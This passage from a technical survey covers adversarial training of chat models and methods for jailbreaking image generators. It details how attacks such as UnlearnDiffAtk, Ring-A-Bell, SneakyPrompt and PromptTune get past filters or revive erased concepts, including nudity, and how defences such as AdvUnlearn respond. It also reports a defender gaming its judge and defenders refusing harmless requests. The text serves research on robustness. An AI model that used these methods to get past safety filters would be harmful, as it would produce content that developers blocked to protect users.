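| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method was the easiest to jailbreak but gave the best balance of answers to harmless requests. Training against a learning attacker may help the defender tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, while making it somewhat less safe on this benchmark. The versions could also differ only in where they fall on the same trade-off between safety and compliance, and telling which is true would require comparing them at equal compliance. All three teams tested on ready-made prompts, so their comparisons don't show whether a learning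 attacker improves robustness to PAIR or GCG.

### Attackers that repeat one trick

Reinforcement learning rewards any prompt that works, so an attacker that finds one reliable tactic can keep earning reward without trying others. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its prompts, even though the original requests varied widely. When they trained the defender as well, through self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. This supports the idea that a learning defender forces the attacker to diversify.

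Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two ways to keep its word choice more random. The first, a bonus for randomness, added some new settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but lowered the attack's success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A slightly larger bonus made the prompts incoherent. The second, which rebalances the training signal from each token, didn't change how the attacker framed requests. Neither method targets the choice of strategy. The team proposes rewarding new strategies but hasn't tested this. The comparison used a fixed GPT-4.1 as the defender, so it fits Liu and colleagues' result but is weaker evidence about joint training.

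MAGIC's attacker found combinations that were missing from its supervised examples, such as role-play followed by a translation into French. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded on 58.0% of requests, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. It lost this advantage against the MAGIC defender it was trained with, where it succeeded on 9.0% of requests and the untrained attacker on 10.5%. The defender had learned to handle this attacker's style, but PAIR could still succeed against it.

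A developer can also stop before repetition does much damage. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies joint training to Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. In each of three rounds, the attacker trains against the current defender and writes new text prompts to go with existing images. The defender then trains on the prompts that work at least half the time, mixed with an equal number of harmless examples.

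SecTOW reduced the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, from 67.3% to 3.0%. It stops training when the variety of the attacker's prompts drops by 10%. Without this check, the success rate was 37.4%, which is good evidence that repetitive prompts make poor training data.

### Defenders that refuse everything

All the methods mix in harmless requests to discourage blanket refusal. In MAGIC, the defender gains 1 point for a harmless reply and loses 1 for a harmful one, then gains or loses another 0.5 depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, refusing everything scores 1.0 on average, and refusing only the harmful ones scores 1.5. This favours the right behaviour, but refusing everything still scores far better than answering everything, which averages zero if the model gives harmful answers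 to harmful requests.

Training on plainly worded harmless requests isn't enough to prevent over-refusal. The version of MAGIC without an attacker answered almost all of XSTest but refused half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. When an attacker disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones, compliance rose above 87% in every version. Written reasoning also helped in Self-RedTeam, where Llama 3.1 answered 93.6% of these requests with it and 52.8% without it.

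SecTOW has a second check, which stops training when the defender refuses 5% of harmless validation examples. Removing this check raised refusals on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, from 0.8% to 13.3%, with almost no gain in safety. Exam questions don't resemble harmful requests, so even with the check, the defender may refuse more than 0.8% of harmless requests on sensitive topics.

### Dependence on the judge

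The judge's mistakes become part of the training goal. When AdvGame's judge scored replies one at a time, rewards on the validation prompts looked better than with paired comparisons, but the attack success rate on HarmBench was three times as high. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, earning a high score without the behaviour the score should measure.

Wen and colleagues' results show a similar gap between judges. On HarmBench's plain requests, the attack success rate against the original Qwen2.5-7B was 25.0% according to Qwen3Guard, their usual judge, and 25.6% according to GPT-4o. After MAGIC training, the rates were 1.9% and 13.4%. MAGIC trains on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, so the model may have learned what that classifier accepts. But the rates for the Self-RedTeam model, which was trained on WildGuard's verdicts, also differed, at 4.7% and 19.4%. The two judges may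 instead disagree more about replies from safety-trained models, which are more often borderline.

Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by training with Qwen3Guard and scoring with WildGuard, and the gains remained. Separate judges also scored their PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming tests. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues took a similar precaution in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), where they trained an attacker on its own. A language model supplied the rewards, separate detectors scored the attacks on goals left out of training, and the attacker still improved. These checks make it unlikely that the gains come only from fooling one judge, but they don't rule out errors that several judges share.

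### Compared with gradient search

GCG and embedding attacks follow the defender's gradients towards the worst input, but an attacker model learns only from the scores of prompts it has tried. If one rewrite in 100,000 works and the attacker never samples it, the defender isn't trained on it, so a low attacker reward doesn't show that the defender is safe. AdvGame also penalises its attacker for straying from ordinary language, which largely excludes strings like GCG's from its search. Paulus and colleagues accept this limit and rely on filters that flag improbable text to catch such strings.

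An attacker model can change a request's framing, tone or language while keeping its purpose, which a small shift in an embedding can't do. Its prompts resemble those of PAIR and TAP, which probably explains AdvGame's large gains against both. People can read the prompts and see which weaknesses they exploit. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's weights, so a developer can train it against a commercial model, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, and reuse it to test others.

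## Finding prompts that make image generators produce blocked content

Attackers search for prompts against image generators much as they do against language models, using gradients, repeated queries or a separate language model that rewrites the request. A picture has no opening words that signal compliance for the search to target, so attackers can instead aim for a high score from an image classifier or a match with a picture that the model should not produce.

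### One search for pictures and text

Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, used one procedure on both kinds of generator. It needs no access to the model beyond sending prompts and seeing the results. In one harmless test, the search had to find four tokens to put before "a picture of the ocean" so that Stable Diffusion 1.5 would draw an aircraft. It could not use tokens closely related to aircraft. The search repeats four steps:

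1. Propose an embedding for each of the four tokens, 3,072 numbers in all.
2. Replace each embedding with the nearest allowed token, which gives text that a user could type.
3. Generate images from the full prompt and score them with an image classifier. The loss is $-\log p(\text{aircraft})$, averaged over the images.
4. Use the losses so far to choose the next embedding, without gradients.

If the classifier gives "aircraft" a probability of 0.02 for one candidate prompt and 0.20 for another, the losses are 3.9 and 1.6, and the search continues from the second prompt. One successful prompt was "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken", although none of its four tokens produced an aircraft by itself.

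The team tried two methods for the last step. Square Attack, an existing attack on image classifiers, changes about a tenth of the numbers at random, tries several versions and keeps the best. TuRBO fits a statistical model to the losses so far and uses it to pick promising candidates in a box around the best one so far. The box grows after a run of improvements and shrinks after a run of failures.

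A search succeeded if the classifier's top label was the target for at least three of five images. Each broad class, such as "wolf", covers several specific ones, such as "timber wolf".

| Task | Target classes | TuRBO | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens allowed | 400 specific | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| Any tokens allowed | 150 broad | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| Related tokens banned | 12 specific | 58.3% | 8.3% |
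| Related tokens banned | 20 broad | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Related tokens banned, followed by a conflicting prompt | Specific | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Related tokens banned, followed by a conflicting prompt | Broad | 37.3% | 0.0% |

Banning related tokens seems to make the task easier, but only because the team tested the ban on classes chosen from earlier successes. Each search used up to 5,000 prompts, or 10,000 with a conflicting prompt. A ResNet18 classifier both guided the search and judged the results, so some successes may be pictures it misclassified.

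To attack the language model Vicuna-13B, Maus and colleagues changed the loss and searched for six tokens instead of four. They looked for text that would make the model's replies as improbable as possible, as measured by a second language model. The text they found often raised the replies' perplexity, a measure of improbability, about tenfold. In one case, Vicuna responded to a question about Python by welcoming the user, in German, to its YouTube channel.

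### Bypassing a filter or reviving an erased concept

Maus and colleagues didn't have to get past any safety measure, because Stable Diffusion draws aircraft on request. When a developer blocks some content, the attacker's task depends on the blocking method.

A filter checks the prompt, the finished picture or both, and withholds the picture if it finds prohibited content, but it leaves the generator unchanged. An attacker can get past a prompt filter with wording that the filter misses but that still produces the intended picture. To get past an image filter, the picture has to show the content without triggering the filter's classifier.

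Concept erasure changes the generator itself, so the attacker has to find an input that makes the altered denoiser produce the erased content. If such an input exists, the erasure may have only weakened the link between certain words and the content, leaving the model still able to draw it.

Three of the methods that researchers have attacked most are Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Forget-Me-Not and concept ablation, which all fine-tune the model to erase unwanted content. A fourth, safe latent diffusion (SLD), steers each denoising step away from such content without changing the model's weights. Its strongest setting is SLD-Max. Researchers usually test SLD alongside the erasure methods.

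### Matching the original model's noise predictions

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, used the original model as a guide for attacking the altered one. Suppose a developer has erased parachutes. The original model draws one from an ordinary prompt, and the attack adds noise to the compressed picture. Each model then predicts that noise, the original with the ordinary prompt and the altered one with the attack prompt. The search adjusts the attack prompt to bring the two predictions together:

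$$\min_{c'}\ \big\lVert\, n_{\theta}(z_t,t,c)-n_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c')\,\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the original and altered models, $c$ and $c'$ are the encoded ordinary and attack prompts, and $z_t$ is the noisy picture at noise level $t$. If the two models' predictions match at every noise level, the altered model removes noise in the same way as the original and should produce a similar picture.

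For a toy picture of two numbers, the original model might predict noise of $(0.6,\,-0.2)$. The altered model predicts $(0.1,\,0.3)$ with the ordinary prompt, which gives a loss of 0.50. An attack prompt that changes the altered model's prediction to $(0.5,\,-0.1)$ lowers the loss to 0.02.

The search runs for 3,000 gradient steps on embeddings and projects them to the nearest tokens at each step. One version starts from scratch with 16 tokens, while the other keeps the original prompt and inserts a new token after every three.

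Chin and colleagues tested only prompts that made the original model produce the content but not the altered one. They generated three images per attacked prompt and counted the attack as successful if a detector found the content in any of them. The detectors were NudeNet for nudity, a YOLO model for cars and a ResNet-18 classifier for French horns. As a control, they inserted random tokens.

| Content | Method | Prompts | Random tokens inserted | Optimised tokens inserted | 16 optimised tokens |
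|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 361 | 14.1% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| Nudity | SLD-Max | 204 | 22.9% | 38.7% | 25.7% |
| Cars | ESD | 91 | 22.7% | 34.9% | 40.4% |
| French horns | ESD | 200 | 18.9% | 29.5% | 62.6% |

Random tokens alone brought the content back for 14% to 23% of the prompts, so the erasure sometimes failed even without a search. Optimising the tokens raised the success rate much more against ESD's erasure of nudity than against SLD-Max.

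The success rates against SLD-Max were low partly because SLD's steering was on during the search, which made effective prompts harder to find. When the team switched the steering off for the search and back on for the test, the success rate of the 16-token version rose from 25.7% to 41.0%.

### UnlearnDiffAtk: the diffusion model as a classifier

Prompting4Debugging needs a second, unaltered model. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the altered model itself as an image classifier.

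A diffusion model can classify a picture even though it learned only to draw. Add noise to the picture, let the denoiser predict the noise under several candidate prompts, and see which prompt gives the smallest error. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability of prompt $c_i$ for a picture $x$ is approximately

$$p(c_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{-e_i}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j}},\qquad e_i=\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\big\lVert\, n-n_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c_i)\,\big\rVert^2$$

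where $n$ is the noise actually added. If a picture of a parachute gives an error of 0.4 under "parachute" and 1.4 under "church", and these are the only candidates, the model assigns "parachute" a probability of 73%.

The attack looks for the prompt $c'$ that the altered model considers most probable for a picture of the erased content. That probability depends on the errors of all the rival prompts, which would take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues avoid it with an upper bound. If $a$ is the error for the attack prompt and $b$ the error for a rival, then

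$$e^{a-b}\le \tfrac12 e^{2a}+\tfrac12 e^{-2b}$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the attack prompt, so the attack can ignore the rivals and simply minimise $a$:

$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\big\lVert\, n-n_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c')\,\big\rVert^2$$

This is the same loss that trained the denoiser, but the attack uses it to change the prompt while the weights stay fixed.

The attacker needs the altered model's weights and a picture of the content from any source. Against ESD, pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked about as well as pictures from version 1.4, the altered model's base. The success rate for churches was 60% with both. The attack puts three to five tokens in front of the original prompt and improves them with 40 steps of PGD, which here projects the embeddings back to real tokens.

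Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with Prompting4Debugging on 50 prompts for each kind of content. They used a ResNet-50 classifier to evaluate the images of objects and a classifier trained on 129 painting styles to evaluate the images in Van Gogh's style.

| Erased content | Method | No attack | Prompting4Debugging | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | ESD | 14% | 56% | 60% |
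| Churches | Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 98% | 96% |
| Parachutes | ESD | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Parachutes | Forget-Me-Not | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Garbage trucks | ESD | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| Garbage trucks | Forget-Me-Not | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh's style | Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 54% | 56% |

The two attacks differ by at most three prompts in any row, so neither is clearly more effective. UnlearnDiffAtk was faster, taking 31 minutes per object prompt while the other attack took 44. ESD was much more robust than Forget-Me-Not, which still drew the erased objects for 40% to 52% of the unmodified prompts. The style results also depend on the success criterion. UnlearnDiffAtk's rate against ESD rises from 32% to 76% if Van Gogh only has to be among the classifier's top three guesses.

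### Ring-A-Bell: searching in the text encoder

*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs only a text encoder, such as the public CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. It requires neither the altered model nor a target picture, so an attacker can prepare prompts before querying the target model.

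The attack first finds a direction in the encoder's output that represents the concept. For dogs, an attacker could write pairs of prompts such as "a park with a dog" and "a park", encode both and average the differences:

$$\hat c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{\text{with}})-f(P_i^{\text{without}})\big]$$

where $f$ is the encoder. The attack then adds this direction to the encoding of an ordinary prompt $P$ and looks for a sequence of $K$ real tokens whose encoding is as close as possible to the result:

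$$\min_{\hat P}\ \big\lVert f(\hat P)-\big(f(P)+\eta\,\hat c\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the prompt should express the concept. If two pairs of prompts differ by $(0.6,\,-0.1)$ and $(0.4,\,0.1)$, the average direction is $(0.5,\,0)$. With $\eta=3$, a prompt encoded as $(0.2,\,0.7)$ gets the target $(1.7,\,0.7)$. A genetic algorithm searches for the tokens by combining and mutating 200 starting prompts over 3,000 generations.

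The search never tests whether the target model will draw the concept. It relies on the altered model still responding to encodings near the target encoding, even if it no longer responds to the usual words.

### Success rates by erasure method

Nudity is the category most of these studies share, and all of them used NudeNet to detect it. The next table gives the ASR before and after each attack. It also includes *DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a query-only method. For UnlearnDiffAtk, it gives only the final rate, which includes prompts that already worked unmodified.

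| Attack | Prompts | ESD | SLD-Max | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | 76.1% | 82.4% | 97.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 95 | 12.6% → 35.8% | 2.1% → 42.1% | 37.9% → 68.4% |
| DiffZOO | 100 | 9% → 52% | 8% → 39% | 37% → 87% |

UnlearnDiffAtk has the highest success rates and the most access to the model, but the studies used different prompts and different numbers of tries, so the table doesn't rank the attacks reliably. All three studies found Forget-Me-Not to be the weakest or nearly the weakest defence.

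Ring-A-Bell's prompts raised the success rate from 52.6% to 93.7% even on Stable Diffusion with no erasure, so reviving erased content explains only part of their success. They also express the concept more strongly than the original prompts do, which would help against any model. Still, the rise from 2.1% to 42.1% on SLD-Max shows that such prompts can overcome a defence that stopped nearly all the originals.

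Hsu and colleagues also ran the altered models' outputs through Stable Diffusion's image filter. On ESD, the filter cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 35.8% to 9.5% for nudity, but only from 54.0% to 49.2% on 250 prompts about violence.

For violence, the rates depend heavily on the threshold set for Q16, the classifier these studies used to judge whether images were inappropriate. With a threshold of 0.5, Hsu and colleagues counted 50.4% of unmodified prompts as successes against Forget-Me-Not. Dang and colleagues found that this threshold caused too many false alarms, so they raised it to 0.95 and counted 2%, though on a different set of prompts.

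### Attacks that only send queries

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) gets past filters by replacing the words in a prompt that are likely to trigger them with made-up words. A reinforcement learning policy assembles these words from pieces of the encoder's vocabulary. The policy receives a penalty if the filter blocks the prompt. Otherwise, its reward is the similarity between the returned picture and the original prompt, which discourages it from passing the filter with a harmless picture.

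In a harmless test, the team fitted Stable Diffusion with a filter that blocked pictures of cats and dogs. SneakyPrompt bypassed it for 99.4% of 100 prompts, with about 17 queries each. Across six filters on Stable Diffusion, its average bypass rate was 96.4%, and its lowest was 78.8%, against a trained text classifier. When the team reused successful prompts, those that had passed image filters worked only 59% to 72% of the time, because the generator starts from new random noise and draws a new picture each time.

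SneakyPrompt worked poorly against the altered models. In tests by Dang and colleagues, its success rate for nudity averaged 17.0% across six of them, compared with 21.3% for the original prompts. A made-up word can hide content from a filter, but it has no particular advantage against a model that has lost its usual association with the content.

DiffZOO uses queries against altered models. For each token in the prompt, another language model suggests 20 replacements. The attack keeps a probability $z_i$ that it will replace token $i$, along with a weight for each suggestion. It samples prompts from these and scores the resulting pictures with an image classifier. To find out which way to change a probability, it tries values slightly above and below the current one:

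$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_i}\approx\frac{\mathcal L(z_i+\delta)-\mathcal L(z_i-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

If the loss is 0.80 at $z_i=0.51$ and 0.84 at 0.49, the estimate is $-2$, so the attack makes the replacement more likely.

DiffZOO's average success rate over six altered models was 58.3% for nudity and 93.3% for violence. A simpler version that picked replacements at random and tested the same number of attack prompts reached 49.8% and about 80%. Most of the success therefore came from trying many substitutions, and the gradient estimates added the rest at a high price. The average running time was 40.3 hours for nudity, compared with 2.2 for the random version. Ring-A-Bell averaged 48.7% for nudity on the same models, calculated from its six individual rates. (Dang and colleagues give 42.67%, which doesn't match those rates.)

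### Language models that write the prompts

*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) points out that prompts with made-up words are easier to detect than prompts in which the whole sentence is rewritten. As with attacks on chat models, a language model can be trained to do the rewriting.

Starting from 66,000 prompts, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B for this task with a method called PromptTune. The untrained model writes two versions of each prompt, and the team runs both through the defended generator. CLIP scores how well each picture matches the original prompt. If at least one score exceeds 0.26, the team trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring version. Once trained, the model writes each new prompt in a single pass, without querying the target.

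The table shows how often prompts passed three filters on the open model SDXL-Turbo. Each range covers three sets of 100 prompts.

| Filter | Original prompt | Untrained attacker | PromptTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 9–46% | 70–91% | 97–100% |
| Text classifier | 10–15% | 23–29% | 70–83% |
| Image classifier | 18–53% | 59–75% | 66–85% |

These are bypass rates, not attack success rates, because they count every prompt that passes, even if the picture no longer shows what the original prompt described. Some of the improvement could come from rewrites that only make the prompt tamer.

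PromptTune was much less effective on altered models than against filters. Models treated with MACE, another erasure method, rarely block a prompt outright, so Jiang and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely the generated images matched the original prompts. PromptTune raised the average similarity only from 0.214–0.258 to 0.219–0.260, which means it did little to revive the erased concept.

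PromptTune's rewrites can also improve a query-based attack when used as its starting prompts. SneakyPrompt passed the text classifier 96% to 98% of the time with them, compared with 46% to 88% without them, and needed fewer queries.

*GenBreak* (2025) trains a language model as its attacker, first on collections of existing jailbreak prompts and then with reinforcement learning. The trained model can produce large numbers of prompts automatically. MAGIC trained its attacker against chat models in much the same way.

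### Transfer to commercial generators

Commercial services usually hide their models' weights and combine several safety measures, so a successful attack often doesn't reveal which measure failed. In 2023, SneakyPrompt succeeded on 57% of prompts against OpenAI's DALL·E 2, using about 24 queries per prompt. It searched by querying DALL·E 2 directly, so this result doesn't measure whether prompts found on one model work on another.

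Chin and colleagues measured transfer by taking nudity prompts that worked on all four of their defended open models and sending them to other generators. The prompts succeeded 56.1% of the time on SDXL (a larger model from the makers of Stable Diffusion), 30.7% on Midjourney and 8.8% on DALL·E 3. Most prompts would probably transfer less well, since these had already worked on four models. Transfer among the open models depended on which model the prompts were found on. Of the prompts found on ESD, 94.9% also worked on SLD-Max, but only 17.8% of those found on SLD-Max worked on ESD.

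Midjourney and DALL·E 2 blocked nearly all the original prompts that contained explicit words, so Hsu and colleagues had to edit their prompts by hand. They reported the number of edits needed instead of a success rate. Dang and colleagues reported success rates of 55% to 85% for DALL·E 2 and Stability AI's generator, but they tested openly available older versions, with 20 prompts per category. The random version of their attack did better in three of the four tests.

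These figures describe services from 2023 and 2024, and attacks have continued since. In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) present rewritten prompts that pass both the text and image filters of DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Other attacks, including *TYPO* (2026) and *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), make the generator write harmful text inside an otherwise ordinary picture. A filter that checks only for prohibited objects and scenes could miss that text.

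## Adversarial training of image generators: AdvUnlearn and its successors

Concept erasure usually trains a model on the plain name of the unwanted content. This training doesn't include prompts like those of UnlearnDiffAtk or Ring-A-Bell, which may be why such prompts revive the content so often. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes an attack part of the erasure process. Its method, AdvUnlearn, made erased concepts much harder to revive, but the first version badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures. Three later methods try to improve on its robustness, speed or picture quality.

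### The erasure loss and the attack inside it

AdvUnlearn builds on ESD, which keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its noise predictions for the concept's name, $c_e$, and for an empty prompt, $\varnothing$. The difference between the two is the effect of the name on the picture. ESD trains the model to apply the opposite effect:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_e)=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert\, n_{\theta}(z_t,t,c_e)-\Big[n_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\big(n_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_e)-n_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)\Big]\Big\rVert^2$$

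Here $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights, $\theta$ is the weights being trained, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose a developer wants to erase churches from a model whose pictures consist of just two numbers. The original model predicts noise of $(0.2,\,0.1)$ for the empty prompt and $(0.6,\,-0.1)$ for "church", so the word adds $(0.4,\,-0.2)$. With $\eta=1$, the altered model learns to predict $(0.2,\,0.1)-(0.4,\,-0.2)=(-0.2,\,0.3)$ for "church".

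AdvUnlearn replaces the name with an adversarial prompt $c^*$, which it finds again at every update:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)\qquad\text{where}\qquad c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, n_{\theta}(z_t,t,c')-n_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_e)\,\big\rVert^2$$

The inner loop uses the loss from Prompting4Debugging, which compares the altered model's noise predictions with the original's. The attack and the defence have different losses, whereas in the min-max objective they share one, so Zhang and colleagues treat training as a two-level problem, with the attack on the lower level and the erasure on the upper one.

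The training attack puts a random embedding in front of the concept's name and improves it with 30 gradient steps. The model then takes one training step, and the cycle repeats 1,000 times. CAT, the embedding method for chat models, shifts the embeddings of the request itself, but this approach worked less well in AdvUnlearn. In the final version of AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 21% of prompts when the training attack added a prefix, 45% when it shifted the concept's own embedding, and 37% when it replaced that embedding.

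### The damage to ordinary pictures

Researchers usually measure picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They run a set of real photographs and a set of generated pictures through an image classifier called Inception, record its internal features, and compare the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

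Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real pictures, and an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the generated ones, the FID is $1+2.25=3.25$. Because of the standard deviation term, a model that generates nearly the same picture every time scores badly even if that picture looks fine.

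Zhang and colleagues computed FID on 10,000 pictures generated from captions of everyday scenes. The table shows their results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, with UnlearnDiffAtk as the test attack.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with the attack added | Denoiser | 43.48% | 26.48 |
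| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding the attack to ESD lowered the ASR by nearly 30 percentage points, but the FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. ESD's loss has no term to protect other content, and a stronger attack pushes the weights further from their original values.

To counter this, the team added a second term to the upper level:

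$$\gamma\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\lVert\, n_{\theta}(z_t,t,\tilde c)-n_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\tilde c)\,\big\rVert^2$$

Each update uses five prompts $\tilde c$ from a list of 243 ordinary ones of the form "a photo of a [object]". The term penalises the model when its predictions for these prompts differ from the original model's. It has the same purpose as the ordinary conversations in R2D2 and CAT.

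This restored image quality, lowering the FID to 19.88, but removed most of the robustness. The ASR rose to 64.79%, only about 8 points below that of ordinary ESD.

### Why the text encoder worked better

ESD normally trains the denoiser. When Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder instead, AdvUnlearn's ASR fell from 64.79% to 21.13%, with a slightly better FID. They chose the encoder partly because earlier work had traced many image attributes to a few of its components, whereas the denoiser spreads them over many layers. The encoder also has fewer parameters, so training converges faster. Training the encoder probably also helps because a prompt can affect the image only through the encoder's output.

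Nudity required training many of the encoder's layers. For objects and styles, training the first layer alone gave satisfactory results.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the attack. ESD on the text encoder had an ASR of only 3.52% without adversarial training, though its FID of 59.10 shows that the model had lost much of its ability to generate realistic images. The comparisons lack a text encoder trained with ESD and the ordinary prompts but no attack, which would show how much of AdvUnlearn's robustness comes from the inner loop and how much from the choice of encoder. The gain from using more attack steps is indirect evidence that the inner loop matters.

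Using one attack step instead of 30 cut the time per update from 79 seconds to 12 on the same graphics processor, so a full run of 1,000 updates would take about 3.4 hours instead of 22. One-step training kept most of the benefit, though the ASR rose from 21.13% to 28.87% and the FID from 19.34 to 19.92.

The choice of ordinary prompts mattered more than the number of attack steps. The team used GPT-4 to remove prompts that might lead to nude pictures even without mentioning nudity. Without this filter, the attack success rate (ASR) was 38.03%, probably because such prompts train the model to keep some of what it should forget. A filtered list based on another set of object names gave an ASR of 45.07%. The weight $\gamma$ balances safety against usefulness. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 made pictures match their captions better but increased the ASR from 13% to 37%.

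### Results for nudity, style and objects

| Erased content | ESD, ASR | AdvUnlearn, ASR | ESD, FID | AdvUnlearn, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 18.18 | 19.34 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 18.71 | 16.96 |
| Churches | 60% | 6% | 20.95 | 18.06 |
| Parachutes | 58% | 14% | 21.40 | 17.78 |
| Tench (a fish) | 48% | 4% | 18.12 | 17.26 |
| Garbage trucks | 26% | 8% | 24.81 | 17.92 |

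AdvUnlearn was more robust than ESD for all six kinds of content, as measured by ASR. Its picture quality, as measured by FID, was better than ESD's for objects and styles but not for nudity. The object tests used 50 prompts each, so differences of one or two prompts (2 to 4 percentage points) mean little.

Three other erasure methods had an even lower ASR for nudity, but much worse image quality. SalUn reached 11.27% with an FID of 33.62. ScissorHands and EraseDiff reached 7.04% and 2.11%, but their FIDs were 128.53 and 233.31, and they generated similar images whatever the prompt, much as a chatbot can resist jailbreaks by refusing every request.

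### Attacks that AdvUnlearn didn't train on

Zhang and colleagues describe UnlearnDiffAtk as an unseen attack because AdvUnlearn trains with the loss from Prompting4Debugging. But the two attacks work in much the same way, so robustness to UnlearnDiffAtk is weak evidence that AdvUnlearn's robustness transfers to unseen attacks. The two also succeeded at almost the same rates on every erased model in the study, including AdvUnlearn (21.13% and 19.72%).

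Two other attacks, PEZ and PH2P, generate an entire prompt to match a target picture. They succeeded on at most 6% of prompts for any of the six concepts. The team didn't report their success rates against ESD, so the low rates might reflect weak attacks more than a strong defence.

A fifth attack, Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE), was much more successful. It learns a new embedding from several pictures of the erased content and inserts it into the prompt as if it were a word. Its ASR was 28% for Van Gogh's style, compared with 2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. It was 36% for churches, 48% for parachutes, and 39.44% for nudity.

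AdvUnlearn also trains on embeddings, so using embeddings doesn't by itself explain CCE's success. CCE learns from several images and can run a much longer search. Like other embedding attacks, it requires access to the model's weights.

### S-GRACE: fewer but better-aimed attacks

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that AdvUnlearn spends too much computation on poor attacks. The attack's loss is an average over random noise and noise levels. AdvUnlearn estimates it from one random sample at each step, which gives only a rough direction for improving the attack. More samples would make the estimate more accurate, but each one takes another pass through the denoiser.

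To measure the effect, the team stopped ESD partway through erasing three concepts and attacked the half-erased models. They used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the concept. Attacks averaged 26.2 with 100 samples over ten steps, 25.0 with ten samples, and 23.8 with a single sample.

Their method, S-GRACE, uses only one sample but adds a guide to the attack's loss:

$$\big\lVert\, n-n_{\theta}(z_t,t,c^*)\,\big\rVert^2+\lambda\Big(1-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(c_e),f(c^*)\big)\Big)$$

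The first term is UnlearnDiffAtk's loss. In the second, $f$ is the original text encoder and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two encodings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The guide keeps the attack close to the concept's meaning when the single sample would lead it away. It raised the score from 23.8 to 24.7, nearly the score with ten samples.

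S-GRACE also erases the concept without running the denoiser. It trains a new encoder $f_\theta$ to minimise

$$\big[1+\mathrm{sim}(f(c_e),f_\theta(c^*))\big]+\alpha\big[1-\mathrm{sim}(f(c^*),f_\theta(c^*))\big]+\beta\,\lVert f(a)-f_\theta(a)\rVert^2$$

averaged over several attacks $c^*$ and ordinary prompts $a$. The first term moves the attack's encoding away from the concept. The second keeps it from moving too far, so that the model draws something related instead of nonsense. The third leaves the encodings of ordinary prompts alone. GPT-4 supplies 16 of these prompts, chosen because they often appear alongside the concept.

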